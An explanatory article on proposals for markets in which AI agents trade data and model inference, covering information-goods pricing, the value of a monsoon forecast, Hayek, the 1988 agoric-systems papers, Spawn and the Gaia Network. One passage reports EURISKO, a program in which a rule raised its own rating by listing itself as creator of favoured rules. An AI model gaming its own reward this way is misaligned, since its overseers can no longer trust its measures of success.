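# Market-based architectures for sharing data and inference among AI agents

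## What AI agents would trade, and why a market is proposed

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on behalf of a person, a firm or another AI system, known as its principal. It often needs something it does not have, such as records, a forecast or an answer from a more capable model. Since the 1980s researchers have proposed markets in which agents sell each other data, predictions or model runs. Jordan (2025) argues in *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* that a market is a better analogy for emerging AI systems than a search engine, a chatbot or a personal secretary. Other researchers propose that one central program assign the work instead, and some information may do the most good if its owners give it away.

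Suppose the manager of a farm in monsoon country asks an agent whether to plant cotton or millet this year. The agent has the farm's records and a general-purpose language model. It could buy thirty years of daily rainfall readings from a nearby weather station. It could pay for a prediction from a specialised soil model, or send the whole question to a stronger language model than its own. It could also hand the problem to an agronomy service and get back a planting plan. Each option costs money, and the agent has to choose before seeing what any of them would contribute.

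### Data, inference and finished services

The rainfall series is data, so the buyer gets a copy and does the analysis. The soil prediction and the stronger model's answer come from inference, which means running a trained model to get an output. Providers keep the model and sell inference by the query or by the token (a word or a piece of one). The planting plan is a finished service, for which the seller decides which data and models to use and the buyer sees only the result.

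Statisticians use "inference" differently, to mean drawing conclusions about unknown quantities from data. Jordan illustrates this with two databases. A bank that computes its clients' average balance is only describing the clients it has. A hospital that uses past patients' records to estimate how a new patient will respond to a treatment is doing statistical inference, because the new patient is not in the records. The farm agent does statistical inference when it estimates this year's monsoon from thirty earlier ones, whether or not it pays anyone to run a model.

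Software already makes small purchases of this kind. In May 2025 the crypto exchange Coinbase launched x402, a protocol that builds payment into an ordinary web request. When a program requests something, the server replies with a price and a payment address, and the program pays from its wallet and gets access, with no account or human approval. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), citing the blockchain analysts Chainalysis, reports that x402 had carried more than 165 million payments worth over $50 million by September 2026. About 87% of payments were for ten cents or less. Model inference was the largest category, at perhaps two cents for an answer and eight for a piece of code, followed by data and search. These figures are a better guide to what is on sale, and at roughly what price, than to how much agents trade, because *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) found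 that most of the volume on x402 does not come from agents and that much of it is not commerce at all.

### Why information is awkward to sell

All three goods are largely information goods, which are costly to produce and cheap to copy. A weather station needs instruments and decades of upkeep, but another copy of its readings costs almost nothing. A model run uses computing time, but its output is as easy to copy as any other text. Competition normally pushes a good's price towards the cost of producing one more unit. For a rainfall series, that cost is about zero, so a price at that level would leave nothing to pay for the instruments. Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1997), in *Aggregation and Disaggregation of Information Goods*, concluded that this pricing rule is not sensible for such goods. Varian (1997), in *Versioning Information Goods*, recommended that sellers instead set prices by what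 the good is worth to the buyer.

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use leaves no less of it for others. A dataset is mostly non-rival, unlike an apple, and this changes how a seller should price it. In an example from *Revenue-Optimal Pricing for Budget-Constrained Buyers in Data Markets* (2026), one buyer can pay 2 for a dataset and every other buyer can pay 1.9. Someone selling a single apple to such buyers should charge 2, but with a hundred buyers, the dataset's owner earns 190 by charging 1.9 and only 2 by charging 2. The usual account of how prices settle, in which the price moves until demand equals supply, also fails for data because a dataset never runs out. In ordinary markets with simple preferences, a handful of competing sellers would have no reason to change a price that balances supply and demand. *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (2026), which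 models the buyers as AI agents, points out that this no longer holds for data.

Non-rivalry has limits, since a harvest forecast is worth much less to a grain trader once every other trader has it. *Pricing the Unpriced Asset* (2026) notes that a non-exclusive licence may lose value with each further licence the owner grants. It gives public weather data as the opposite case, with hardly any rivalry and substantial economic value.

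Information is also hard to take back. Once an agent has read a rainfall series, the seller cannot verify that the agent has returned it, and the agent may have passed on a copy. The problem is worse for the people whom the data describe. In an example from Jordan, a lender learns about its customers while serving them, then sells what it has learned to third parties. The customers lose control of their data and get no new service, so they have reason to leave unless the lender can promise them some protection.

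Buyers also have trouble judging the quality of data. The seller of a rainfall series knows how often the gauge was broken and the buyer does not, which economists call information asymmetry. Buyers of used cars have the same problem, but inspecting the car helps. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that inspection helps less with data because a sample of a dataset is already worth something by itself, whereas learning that a car runs well is useful only to someone who then buys it. The extreme case is the inspection paradox, in which a buyer must see information to judge it and, having seen it, no longer needs to pay.

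Finally, the same information is worth different amounts to different buyers. A post proposing the *Gaia Network*, a network for sharing models and their predictions, describes a hypothetical company that has nutritional data and negotiates with each hedge fund separately, with no principled way to set a fair price. Food companies, logistics firms and public health agencies might want the same data for other purposes.

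### What a forecast is worth

Decision theory has a standard measure for this. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out with a piece of information than without it, before subtracting its price. For perfect information, *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) gives the formula as

value = E[ max over d of f(d, X) ] − max over d of E[ f(d, X) ]

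Here X is the unknown state of the world, d is one of the options, f(d, X) is the payoff from that option in that state, and E is the average over states, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term, the decision maker learns the state and then picks the best option for it. The second term differs only in that the decision maker must pick before learning the state, so the same option applies in every state.

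In the farm example, the manager thinks an early monsoon has a probability of 0.6 and a late one 0.4. The payoffs per hectare used here are invented.

| | Early monsoon (0.6) | Late monsoon (0.4) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | $1,000 | $200 | $680 |
| Millet | $600 | $500 | $560 |
| Best crop for the weather | $1,000 | $500 | $800 |

Without a forecast, the manager plants cotton and expects $680 a hectare. With a perfect forecast, the manager plants cotton before an early monsoon and millet before a late one, and expects $800. The perfect forecast is therefore worth $120 a hectare, or $12,000 on a farm of 100 hectares, and a manager who cares only about the average result should pay no more than that. The forecast doesn't change what the manager plants in early years, so all of the gain comes from late years, when switching to millet earns an extra $300 a hectare (0.4 ×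 $300 = $120).

Real forecasts are sometimes wrong, and *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (2024) notes that an imperfect measurement cannot be worth more than a perfect one. Suppose the forecast is right 80% of the time, whether the monsoon is early or late. The manager's prior (the probability before seeing the forecast) is 0.6 for an early monsoon. The posterior (the probability after seeing it) is about 0.86 if the forecast is for early rain and 0.27 if it is for late rain. Cotton is the better choice whenever the probability of early rain is above 0.43, so the manager still switches to millet if the forecast is for late rain. The expected payoff is $728, and the forecast is worth $48.

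A neighbour has the same land and the same two crops but starts out 90% sure of early rain. After a forecast of late rain, the neighbour still puts the probability of early rain at 0.69, which is above 0.43, and plants cotton anyway, so the 80% forecast is worth nothing to this buyer. A forecast's value also depends on the choices available. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) shows that when information is worth more in one decision problem than in another, the first problem amounts to the second with a separate decision added. For example, a manager who also has to decide how many workers to hire can get more out of the same forecast.

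*Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this from a field experiment in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana, with five farmers in each. The researchers asked farmers when they expected the monsoon, then offered a randomly chosen group of villages an accurate forecast about 40 days before the rains. Some farmers had expected the monsoon up to four weeks earlier than others. After the offer, the beliefs of farmers in the forecast villages were 26% closer to the true date than those of farmers in the control villages. The forecast that year was for an average monsoon. This was good news for farmers who had expected late rain, and they raised their investment by 0.31 standard deviations. Farmers who had expected average timing changed nothing. Those who had expected early rain seem to have cut back a little, though that estimate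 is too noisy to rely on. Food consumption per head rose by 7% across all farmers offered the forecast. Effects on farm profits were harder to estimate, partly because floods hit many of the villages in July.

The definition must be extended to cover inference, because a stronger model may be worth paying for even if it adds no new facts about the weather. In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) imagine a secret worth $1,000,000 in a safe whose combination is 40 binary digits. The first 20 digits reveal nothing about the secret, so by the ordinary measure they are worth nothing. But anyone would pay for them, because they cut the search from about a trillion combinations to about a million. Halpern and Pass therefore count uncertainty about what a computation will output, and how long it will take, as part of the unknown state of the world, so that the same formula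 covers the value of a better computation. On the farm, the stronger model may simply work out implications of the existing records that the agent's own model could not.

A seller cannot determine any of these values from the dataset or the model, because they depend on the buyer's prior, options and stakes. The buyer has to estimate how accurate the forecast is before receiving it.

### Hayek's argument for prices

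The case for letting prices handle this goes back to a dispute about socialism. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) in response to Oskar Lange and others who believed that a planned economy could allocate resources rationally. Hayek granted that allocation would be a matter of logic if someone had all the relevant facts, but he argued that nobody does. Much of the knowledge needed is of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is sailing half empty. This knowledge is scattered among many people and goes out of date quickly. It is also lost when it is turned into statistics, which lump together things that differ in ways that matter on the spot. Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the people who have the knowledge.

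Those people still need to know something about the rest of the world, and they learn it from prices. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal, and its price rises. Users of tin economise and makers of substitutes expand, though hardly any of them know what happened or need to. The price reflects how scarce tin is relative to everything else, without anyone having to collect the facts in one place.

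A price reflects a good's scarcity but leaves out nearly everything else, including the reasons for the scarcity, the evidence for it and how certain anyone is that it will last. Hayek saw this economy of information as the price system's great merit, and for tin it mostly is. The omission matters more when the good is itself information. A price of five cents for a monsoon forecast contains neither the forecast nor its track record, and two agents with conflicting forecasts cannot reconcile them by comparing their prices. Prices are reliable signals of scarcity only if buyers choose reasonably well. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) warns that if AI buyers are biased towards certain marketplaces, or if third parties can manipulate their choices, prices may stop aggregating information.

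Hayek's premise may also not hold for software. *Beyond the Sum* (2025), which favours markets for AI agents, points out that agents, unlike people, can pass on what they have learned perfectly. A company that runs a thousand agents could pool their records overnight. Hayek's argument is stronger where the agents belong to different owners who have reasons to withhold information, or where knowledge changes too quickly to centralise and use effectively, as *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) puts it in a modern reading of his essay.

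### A market, an orchestrator or free sharing

Most systems of several AI models today use an orchestrator, a program or model that assigns work to other models by instruction, rather than prices. The orchestrator breaks a request into a plan, sends each part to a specialised model and assembles the results. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) lists three advantages of this approach, which are clear data flows, less effort spent on communication between models, and a coherent plan. If one firm owns the weather data, the soil model and the language model, the farm manager would probably gain little from having them negotiate prices.

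Central orchestration has some of the weaknesses Hayek saw in central planning, where the planner lacks knowledge held by others. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) objects that central designs assume either a fixed arrangement of models or a planner with full information, and ignore costs that only the suppliers know. If an orchestrator breaks a task down badly, it also spoils all the work that follows. The other models are poorly placed to notice the mistake because, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) observes, they usually cannot see the whole task. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) adds that a single controller may struggle as the number of agents grows, and that if it fails, the whole system can fail too.

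In a market, the farm agent would announce what it needs, suppliers would make offers, and a mechanism (the rules on who may offer what, who wins and who pays) would determine the outcome. This works without anyone knowing every supplier's costs, as long as each supplier knows its own. *MarketBench* (2026) stresses that if an agent misjudges its chance of success or its expenses, it will bid badly and the market will assign work to the wrong agent. The two designs can also be combined, as in the marketplace that *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) describes, where an orchestrator posts the tasks and the other agents bid for them.

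There is also a strong argument for sharing data for free. At a price of $60 a hectare, the manager in the example would go without the 80% forecast, which is worth $48 on that farm, and that value would be wasted because supplying the forecast would cost almost nothing. In 2025 a programme whose partners included India's agriculture ministry set out to send monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers, without having to work out what each would pay (Precision Development, *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India Kharif 2025*). However, someone still has to fund the forecast. On the conventional view, markets produce too few goods of this kind and under-use the ones they do produce, though Yoo (2007), in *Copyright and Public Good Economics*, disputes this for copyrighted works. Giving data away need not always hurt the owner. Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic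 Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity*, modelled players who bet on a random process with unequal knowledge of its past, and found cases in which a seller could share data at a price of zero and lose nothing. That game is stylised, and a hospital or a firm with close competitors would have other reasons to refuse.

*Markets and Computation*, a 1988 paper by Mark Miller and Eric Drexler, proposes running software itself as a market. The Gaia Network would connect models of the world and reward useful predictions. Advocates of data markets want payment to reach the people who supply the data. Others instead expect AI to arrive as bounded services, which need not trade with one another, or as one general agent that does most things itself. These groups disagree about whether a buyer can judge information before paying for it, whether anyone can price inference and check that it was done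 properly, and whether agents with conflicting beliefs can combine what they know. They also disagree about whether AI agents are competent and honest traders, and whether such markets would stay open or be replaced by a few integrated firms.

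## The 1988 proposal to run software as a market

*Markets and Computation* is one of three companion papers that Mark Miller, then at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, and Eric Drexler, then at MIT, published in 1988. They called software that works as a market "agoric", from *agora*, the Greek word for a marketplace. The traders are "objects", by which Miller and Drexler mean any piece of running software, from a lookup table to a large database. Objects, which may have different owners, trade processor time, storage and the services they produce with these resources.

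### From private data to private property

In early programs, any part could change any data, so one routine could corrupt data that another relied on. Programmers responded with encapsulation, which keeps an object's data private and lets other objects access that data only by sending messages. *Markets and Computation* describes this step as one by which "computer science has reinvented the notion of property rights".

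Processor time remained common property. A round-robin scheduler, for example, gives every process a turn. If two programs run one process each, each gets half of the processor, but if one splits into nine processes, it gets 90%. Miller and Drexler wanted objects to own processor time and storage, as they already owned data, so that each program would pay for what it used. The owner of a machine would charge the objects running on it. Those objects would include the charge in the price of their services, perhaps with a royalty for whoever wrote them, until the bill reached a human user. On a personal computer whose user owned everything, the money would merely circulate and show which activities were expensive.

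*Markets and Computation* illustrates the benefit with two tasks and two computers. The faster computer has special hardware that a fluid simulation badly needs. A theorem prover would benefit slightly from the faster computer too, and it has higher priority, so a scheduler that goes by priority gives it that computer. In a market, the simulation would bid almost nothing for the slower computer, leaving it cheap enough for the theorem prover to choose it, and both tasks would be better placed.

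Most objects would be too simple to bargain, so they would leave bargaining to specialised programs that Miller and Drexler call business agents. For instance, a program that needs a lookup table could request one from an agent that has information on the available designs and their costs. If memory became expensive, the agent could switch to a more compact table without any change to the program that uses it.

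### Auctioning processor time

*Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) proposes auctioning each slice of processor time. The highest bidder runs next and pays the second-highest bid. Because the winner's own bid does not set the price, each bidder does best by bidding what the slice is worth to it, without guessing what others will bid.

In a plain auction of this kind, a process whose bid is too low can get stuck, because it has to be running to raise its bid. Drexler and Miller therefore make bids rise automatically at a fixed rate, as if on an escalator. Suppose the price stays at 10 cents a slice, and a process enters a bid of zero on an escalator that rises by 2 cents a slice. After about five slices the bid reaches 10 cents, the process runs, and it starts again from zero, so it gets about a fifth of the processor. On an escalator twice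 as fast, it would get two fifths. When the price fluctuates, slow escalators tend to win slices while the price is low, so tasks that can wait pay less. A cap on opening bids stops new processes from repeatedly outbidding a process on the fastest escalator, so that process eventually runs. If every process enters a zero bid on the fastest escalator, the auction works like a round-robin scheduler.

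### Charging rent for storage

Garbage collection is the process of finding and deleting data that programs no longer use. Drexler and Miller propose to do this by charging rent for storage. Landlords let space to the highest bidders, the highest unsuccessful bid sets the rent for everyone, and an object that cannot pay loses its space. An object that other objects use often can pay its rent from usage fees. If other objects seldom use it but want to keep it, it charges them a retainer.

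For example, a planting program might use a rainfall summary, which in turn draws on a rainfall archive. In this invented example, the monthly rent is $1 for the program, $2 for the summary and $6 for the archive. Hardly anyone consults the archive, so it charges the summary a $6 retainer. The summary charges the planting program $8 to cover both rents, and the planting program needs $9 from the farm manager. If the manager stops paying, all three run out of money and the landlords reclaim the space, unless someone else pays to keep the archive.

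Suppose three objects sit on three different companies' machines. A refers to B, B refers to C and C refers back to A, but nothing else refers to any of them. An ordinary garbage collector looks for data that nothing refers to, so it would miss this loop. The companies could find the loop by moving all three objects to one machine, but that would reveal the objects' contents to a company the others may not trust. Charging rent removes the loop without anyone inspecting the objects. If each object holds $8 and owes $4 a month, the loop starts with $24 and loses $12 a month. Retainers only move money around the loop, so the money runs out after two months, and in the third the landlords evict all three objects. An outside client could save them by paying A $12 a month. A would keep $4 for rent and pass $8 to B, which would keep $4 and pass $4 to C.

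When several clients want the same object, each has a reason to let the others pay the rent. Splitting the rent equally doesn't work either, because clients can lower their shares by posing as one. Three clients sharing a $30 rent would pay $10 each, but if two of them connected through a go-between and appeared as one client, those two would pay $7.50 each and the third would pay $15.

Drexler and Miller instead ask each client how often it expects to use the object, and divide the rent in proportion to the answers. Each later use then carries a surcharge equal to the rent divided by the total number of uses reported. The object pays the surcharges out to the clients as dividends, in proportion to their shares of the rent. Suppose the rent is $30 and two clients will each use the object five times. If both report honestly, each pays $15, and the later surcharges and dividends cancel out.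 If one reports a single use, it pays only $5 at first, but the surcharge rises to $5 a use. Its own five uses cost it $25, and it gets back a sixth of the surcharges on all ten uses, or $8.33. It pays $21.67 in total, compared with $15 if it had been honest. This result depends on the other client reporting accurately. A client that knew how others were misreporting could sometimes gain by misreporting too.

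The storage scheme has other gaps, most of which Drexler and Miller point out. An object short of rent sends alerts along the chain of clients until they reach one with money, but the money may come too late to prevent an eviction that nobody wants. Drexler and Miller published code for these alerts without running it. Objects could also embezzle the dividends. The proposed remedy is to build most objects from the same standard components, which could recognise and trust one another.

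### Disagreement, reputation and fraud

The proposal applies Hayek's case for prices to thousands of programmers, who each know which of their own tasks are urgent and which hardware suits them. Their programs will also contradict one another. An appendix to *Markets and Computation* argues that deductive logic is a poor model for reasoning in such a system, because participants must be able to hold contradictory statements, and standard logic would then require them to accept every statement. Participants should instead weigh arguments for and against a claim, change their minds, and be sceptical enough to cope with an occasional lie. The appendix does not give a rule for combining two conflicting forecasts.

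Encapsulation can prevent theft, because an object has no way to take what another owns, but fraud is harder to exclude. Miller and Drexler point out in *Comparative Ecology* (1988) that an official fraud detector would have to understand every promise that any object could make, in every protocol. They rely on wary buyers instead, and support this approach with a simulation of repeated games in which players can cooperate or cheat. At first the cheats flourished at the expense of players who always cooperated. As their victims became scarce, the cheats died out, and players who cooperated but retaliated against cheating took over. However, the starting mix of players was chosen to illustrate the point, and a buyer in a real market may not notice that a seller has cheated.

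Reputation could help buyers who trade with a seller only once. A blacklist is useless if a cheat can easily take a new name, so *Markets and Computation* predicts that buyers will look for good reputations instead of avoiding bad ones. A newcomer could post a bond with a third party that it would lose by performing badly. Rating services could buy anonymously, as restaurant critics do, and sell their findings. This all assumes that someone can judge the quality of the service, which is easy for a sorting program but much harder for a seasonal forecast.

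### A marketplace of mind

Miller and Drexler expected agoric systems to speed the development of AI, though the systems would not need AI to work. AI researchers in the 1980s saw the slow work of encoding human knowledge as a major obstacle. *Markets and Computation* proposes paying people to contribute pieces of it. Contributors should put their knowledge into objects that sell answers, because buyers could copy the knowledge if it were sold directly. The owner could keep the object on a secure machine and charge for each use. Over time the knowledge would spread, and competition would push the price of an answer down towards the cost of computing it.

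The market as a whole would also be intelligent in a sense, as Miller and Drexler think human society is, because it could achieve a wide range of goals that people set for it. No single object would need to understand the entire system. Miller and Drexler hoped that selection by paying customers would produce more capable software than anyone could design.

Such selection can go wrong if programs judge their own worth. Miller and Drexler give the example of EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that evolved its own rules of thumb and gave more computing time to those it rated interesting. One rule reached the top rating by listing itself as a creator of whatever rules the program rated interesting. Miller and Drexler propose paying rules in a currency that the rules cannot create. A group of rules that only reward one another would then go broke, like the storage loop.

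AI has since developed differently. Language models acquired much of their knowledge by training on large collections of text, without a market in small pieces of expertise. The advice to sell answers and keep the knowledge private has held up better, since providers now sell inference this way.

### Spawn and the markets for mobile agents

*Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) ran a market for idle time on a network of office workstations. Each idle machine auctioned its next time slice, typically 60 seconds, and charged the winner the second-highest bid. Users received an income in an internal currency and divided it among their tasks, which could pass money on to subtasks. The test programs were simulations made of many independent trials, which are easy to spread across machines.

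Prices behaved much as theory predicts. In one test, six machines were for sale and money entered the system at 6 cents a second, so each machine should have cost 1 cent a second; the measured average was 0.98 cents. In another test, a new task doubled the total funding, and the price doubled within a few auctions. Tasks also received computing time roughly in proportion to their funding. In a simulation with 64 machines, three tasks with funding in the ratio 3:2:1 received time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. The match was less close in a simulation with 36 machines, where tasks with funding in the ratio 10:5:1 received time in the ratio 12.11:4.68:1. Prices evened out more slowly on larger networks, where each machine communicated only with its neighbours.

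Waldspurger and colleagues did not try to protect the system from users who forged money or cheated, so these results show how a market works when no one cheats. Tasks that ran out of money could also lose their work.

Mobile agents are programs that move from one computer to another while running. *Market-based Resource Control for Mobile Agents* (Bredin, Kotz and Rus, 1998) describes a prototype from Dartmouth College in which these agents carried electronic cash to pay for processor time, memory, disk space and database searches. Banks signed each electronic bill and checked that nobody had spent it before. For risky trades, buyer and seller each left a deposit with an arbiter, who kept one side's deposit if the other side complained. In the demonstration, a travelling salesperson's agents visited vendors and bought sound clips.

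A year later, Bredin, Kotz and Rus (1999), in *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems*, argued that payment would give computer owners a reason to admit strangers' agents and would make it expensive to overload a machine on purpose. Their position paper reports no measurements and lists several obstacles. An agent's money is data that the host computer may be able to read. Metering every operation would add too much overhead, while a flat fee would rarely match what an agent used. Buyers and sellers would also need common standards for prices and rules.

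### The cost of bargaining

Markets of this kind did not become the normal way to run computers. *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, 2005) reported that the idea had not caught on in practice, although new projects appeared every few years. One objection is that bargaining may use more resources than it saves. The economist Ronald Coase used a similar argument in 1937 to explain why firms exist. Inside a firm, a manager can give an instruction without advertising, negotiating or sending an invoice.

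Miller and Drexler accepted this argument for small transactions. *Markets and Computation* predicts that small objects will group together into "firms" that use little or no internal pricing and trade only with the outside. It also gives the small size of most software as one reason agoric systems did not yet exist in 1988, since a few people who trusted each other could still plan it. Drexler and Miller concede that their storage scheme has far more overhead than ordinary garbage collection, and would reserve it for large objects. They also suggest ways to reduce accounting, such as checking at random moments which process is running and billing it for the average interval between checks. Each process is then charged the right amount on average, and most runs need no bookkeeping. Their main reply is that even a market with high overhead is better than "doing something blatantly wrong with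 polished efficiency".

Spawn only partly supports this reply. Simulations ran about 10% slower on Spawn than they would have on independent machines, and about 8% slower with two-minute time slices. But most of the slowdown came from keeping detailed logs and loading programs from a single server, so these figures are weak evidence of how much bargaining slows a system.

A separate analysis of a single repeated auction was less favourable. With three bidders whose funds grew by $1, $2 and $3 a round, the price averaged $6 but kept swinging between $3 and $8. The machine also had to exchange messages with every bidder before it could allocate any time. Waldspurger and colleagues noticed that the average price was the sum of the three incomes. They proposed skipping the auction and giving the bidders one sixth, one third and one half of the machine, which achieves the intended shares at once,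 with a stable price and much less communication.

That shortcut works well when every task needs the same resource, such as more time on one processor. But a scheduler can't use it to decide which of two different computers should run a simulation and which should run a theorem prover, and Miller and Drexler wanted prices to convey this kind of knowledge. Their argument is therefore more promising for AI agents choosing among models with different abilities and owners, provided that the gain from a better choice exceeds the overhead of bidding.

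## The Gaia Network, a market for causal models and their predictions

Miller and Drexler expected programs in a market to contradict one another, but they gave no rule for combining conflicting forecasts. That is the main purpose of the Gaia Network, which Rafael Kaufmann and Roman Leventov proposed in December 2023. Its nodes would hold models of different parts of the world, exchange conclusions, and credit one another for useful ones. Kaufmann and Leventov hoped that scientists and businesses would join for their own reasons. The network could then also supply the world model for the Open Agency Architecture, a plan for building powerful AI safely.

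### Models with a shared vocabulary

*Gaia Network* likens the design to the Web, with causal models in place of pages. A causal model represents how one thing affects another, which lets users answer what-if questions, such as how much a field would yield with less rain. Each node holds a model of one target, which may be a single farm or a whole class, such as all farms. A machine-readable description of the target specifies which data the model receives and which equipment, if any, it controls. Several nodes could hold competing models of the same target, whereas Wikipedia has one article on each topic. Users would choose the model that predicts best for them.

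The models must also be probabilistic, so that each node can start from a prior and update it on data. Kaufmann and Leventov illustrate this with a plant geneticist testing a new strain of maize. In their invented data, two farms grow the old strain for two years and two other farms grow the new one. The average yield is 16.25 for the old strain and 35.75 for the new. The farms also differ in soil and rainfall, so the geneticist's model estimates the effects of soil, rainfall and strain separately. Some quantities in the model, such as last year's rainfall on one farm, matter only there, while others, such as the typical gain from a gene-editing technique, matter to researchers everywhere.

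To join the network, the geneticist labels each of these general quantities, or parameters, with a term from a shared vocabulary called the Gaia Ontology. One label might stand for the percentage gain in maize yield from CRISPR, a method of gene editing. The software then finds other studies with the same label, combines their posteriors into a pooled distribution, and uses it as the geneticist's prior. Scientists now do this work by hand in meta-analyses, which take so long that most parameters never get one. After running the model on the new trial, the geneticist publishes an updated posterior for others to use but keeps the raw yields private. If two studies define a parameter differently, a contributor can publish a "lens" model that translates between the definitions.

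Each node records its successive beliefs in an update chain, which it can add to but never delete from. In an April 2023 architecture draft, Kaufmann proposed that nodes sign these records cryptographically and store the model along with the beliefs it produced, so that an auditor could rerun the calculation. Gaia's nodes may each keep their own version of the network's knowledge, unlike participants in a blockchain, who must all agree on one record.

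### Pooling two maize studies

Kaufmann and Leventov describe the pooled distribution as a "sort of weighted average" and give no formula for it. A standard choice in statistics is to weight each estimate by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard deviation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one study puts the yield gain at 10% with a standard deviation of 2, and another puts it at 14% with a standard deviation of 4. Their precisions are 0.25 and 0.0625, so the first study gets four times the weight of the second:

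pooled gain = (0.25 × 10 + 0.0625 × 14) / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 10.8

If the studies are independent, their precisions add up, and the pooled standard deviation is about 1.8, lower than in either study. But a formula that averaged the standard deviations as well as the means would also fit Kaufmann and Leventov's description. With the same weights, that formula would also give 10.8%, but its standard deviation would be 2.4, making the result less certain than the better study alone. A farmer might spend a different amount on the new seed depending on which result they were given.

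Nodes also choose their own weights. A node that doubts the second study and halves that study's precision gets a pooled gain of about 10.4%. Two honest nodes with the same evidence can therefore reach different pooled answers. Kaufmann and Leventov accept this, at least in the short term. They suggest that a node could base its weights on the credit other nodes have given a study, on a web of trust, or on a model of study quality that considers the publisher's credentials and code. They expect nodes to settle on the same weighting methods as evidence about quality accumulates.

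New data bring the two nodes closer. If the geneticist's own trial shows a gain of 16% with a standard deviation of 3, a node that started from 10.8% moves to 12.2%, and one that started from 10.4% moves to 12.0%, so the gap shrinks by more than half. However, the geneticist's posterior now includes the two earlier studies, so a node that combined it with those studies as if all three were independent would count the earlier evidence twice. The geneticist can avoid this by switching off the imported prior and publishing the trial's result alone, but the proposal does not require it.

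Some quantities vary from farm to farm, and for these Kaufmann's draft proposes partial pooling. Each farm keeps its own estimate, but the software pulls it towards the average for similar farms, and pulls harder if the farm has little data. A new farm's estimate would start near the average and move away from it as data from its own harvests came in.

### Free energy as a unit of account

A market also needs a measure of what each contribution is worth. Kaufmann and Leventov propose free energy reduction, an idea from statistical physics by way of neuroscience. Informally, free energy is the mismatch between a model's beliefs and the information it has. Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, give the formula for the version known as variational free energy:

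F(q) = E[ ln q(x) − ln p(x, o) ]

Here x is the unknown state of the world and o is what the node has observed. The node's model gives them a joint probability p(x, o). The node's current belief about x is q(x), and E is the average over q. F is smallest when q equals the correct posterior. Even then, F can be above zero, because the model may give the observations a low probability. Exact posteriors often take too much computation, so many programs lower F step by step until q is a good approximation.

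The manager in the cotton and millet example thought early rain had a probability of 0.6, and could buy a forecast that is right 80% of the time. If the forecast is for late rain, F is 1.05 after the manager's node receives it but before the node changes its beliefs. Once the node lowers its probability of early rain to 0.27, F falls to 0.82. The node would credit the forecaster with the difference of 0.23 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.4 bits).

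The neighbour who was 90% sure of early rain moves to 69% after the same forecast, and F falls by 0.12. This neighbour would also credit the forecaster, although the forecast was worth nothing to them because they would plant cotton either way. Variational free energy falls when a node learns, whether or not this improves a decision. Kaufmann and Leventov therefore add a second quantity, expected free energy, which scores a plan partly by how likely it is to bring about what the node's owner wants and partly by how much the node expects to learn.

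The node that receives a contribution calculates the contribution's value from its effect on the node's own beliefs, and credits the contributor. The credit therefore depends on the order in which contributions arrive. The table shows this for a node that starts with a vague estimate of the maize gain (a standard deviation of 10) and receives the two studies one after the other. As a simple measure of credit, it uses the fall in the node's uncertainty, in nats.

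| Which study arrives first | Credit to the study with standard deviation 2 | Credit to the study with standard deviation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The one with standard deviation 2 | 1.63 | 0.11 |
| The one with standard deviation 4 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The total is the same in both cases, but the weaker study earns nine times as much if it comes first. A market that paid on this basis would reward researchers for publishing quickly, which could be useful, but would pay very little for a study that confirms an earlier one. Kaufmann's draft mentions Shapley values as an alternative. These average a contributor's credit over all possible orders, so the two studies would get 1.19 and 0.55 whichever came first.

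### From credits to prices

Credits recorded by different nodes are hard to compare. Walters and colleagues use a formula for expected free energy in which each node's owner states how much more desirable the best outcome is than the worst. On the farm, payoffs range from $200 to $1,000 a hectare. If the owner calls the best outcome 100 times as desirable as the worst, a forecast that adds $48 a hectare is worth about 0.28 nats to the node. If the owner says 10,000 times, the same forecast is worth 0.55 nats. Walters and colleagues designed the formula to measure risk, where only relative values matter, but credits need a common scale to work as a currency.

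Kaufmann and Leventov concede that nodes would need to agree on "local exchange rates" between their private credits, and that differences in how scientific fields build models distort comparisons further. For now, they suggest scaling each field's credits by a constant, but they don't say how to find it. *Gaia Network* adds that automatic pricing and trading would require more work on fungibility, meaning whether one credit can stand in for another.

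The network's designers have sketched how trading might work. Before buying, a node would estimate how much one more observation from a seller should improve its beliefs and plans, on average, and would pay no more than that improvement was worth. The seller would set a minimum price that covered its costs, or charge nothing if it wanted to share. The two would bargain between these limits and record the payment on a shared ledger. After the sale, the buyer would see what the data were worth and revise its opinion of the seller. Buyers would thus pay according to the seller's record, without seeing the data first. This suits a seller with a long record, such as a weather station that sells readings every day, better than a newcomer with a single dataset.

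Models would be sold as well as data, and the sketch gives sellers a reason to make their models general. A model that fits only one farm in Wisconsin has no buyers. If its owner gives it away and a farm in New Zealand adapts it, the New Zealand farm owes the owner nothing for what the adapted version earns. The owner would do better to build a general model of maize and add the Wisconsin farm's details separately, because other farms could then use the general part unchanged.

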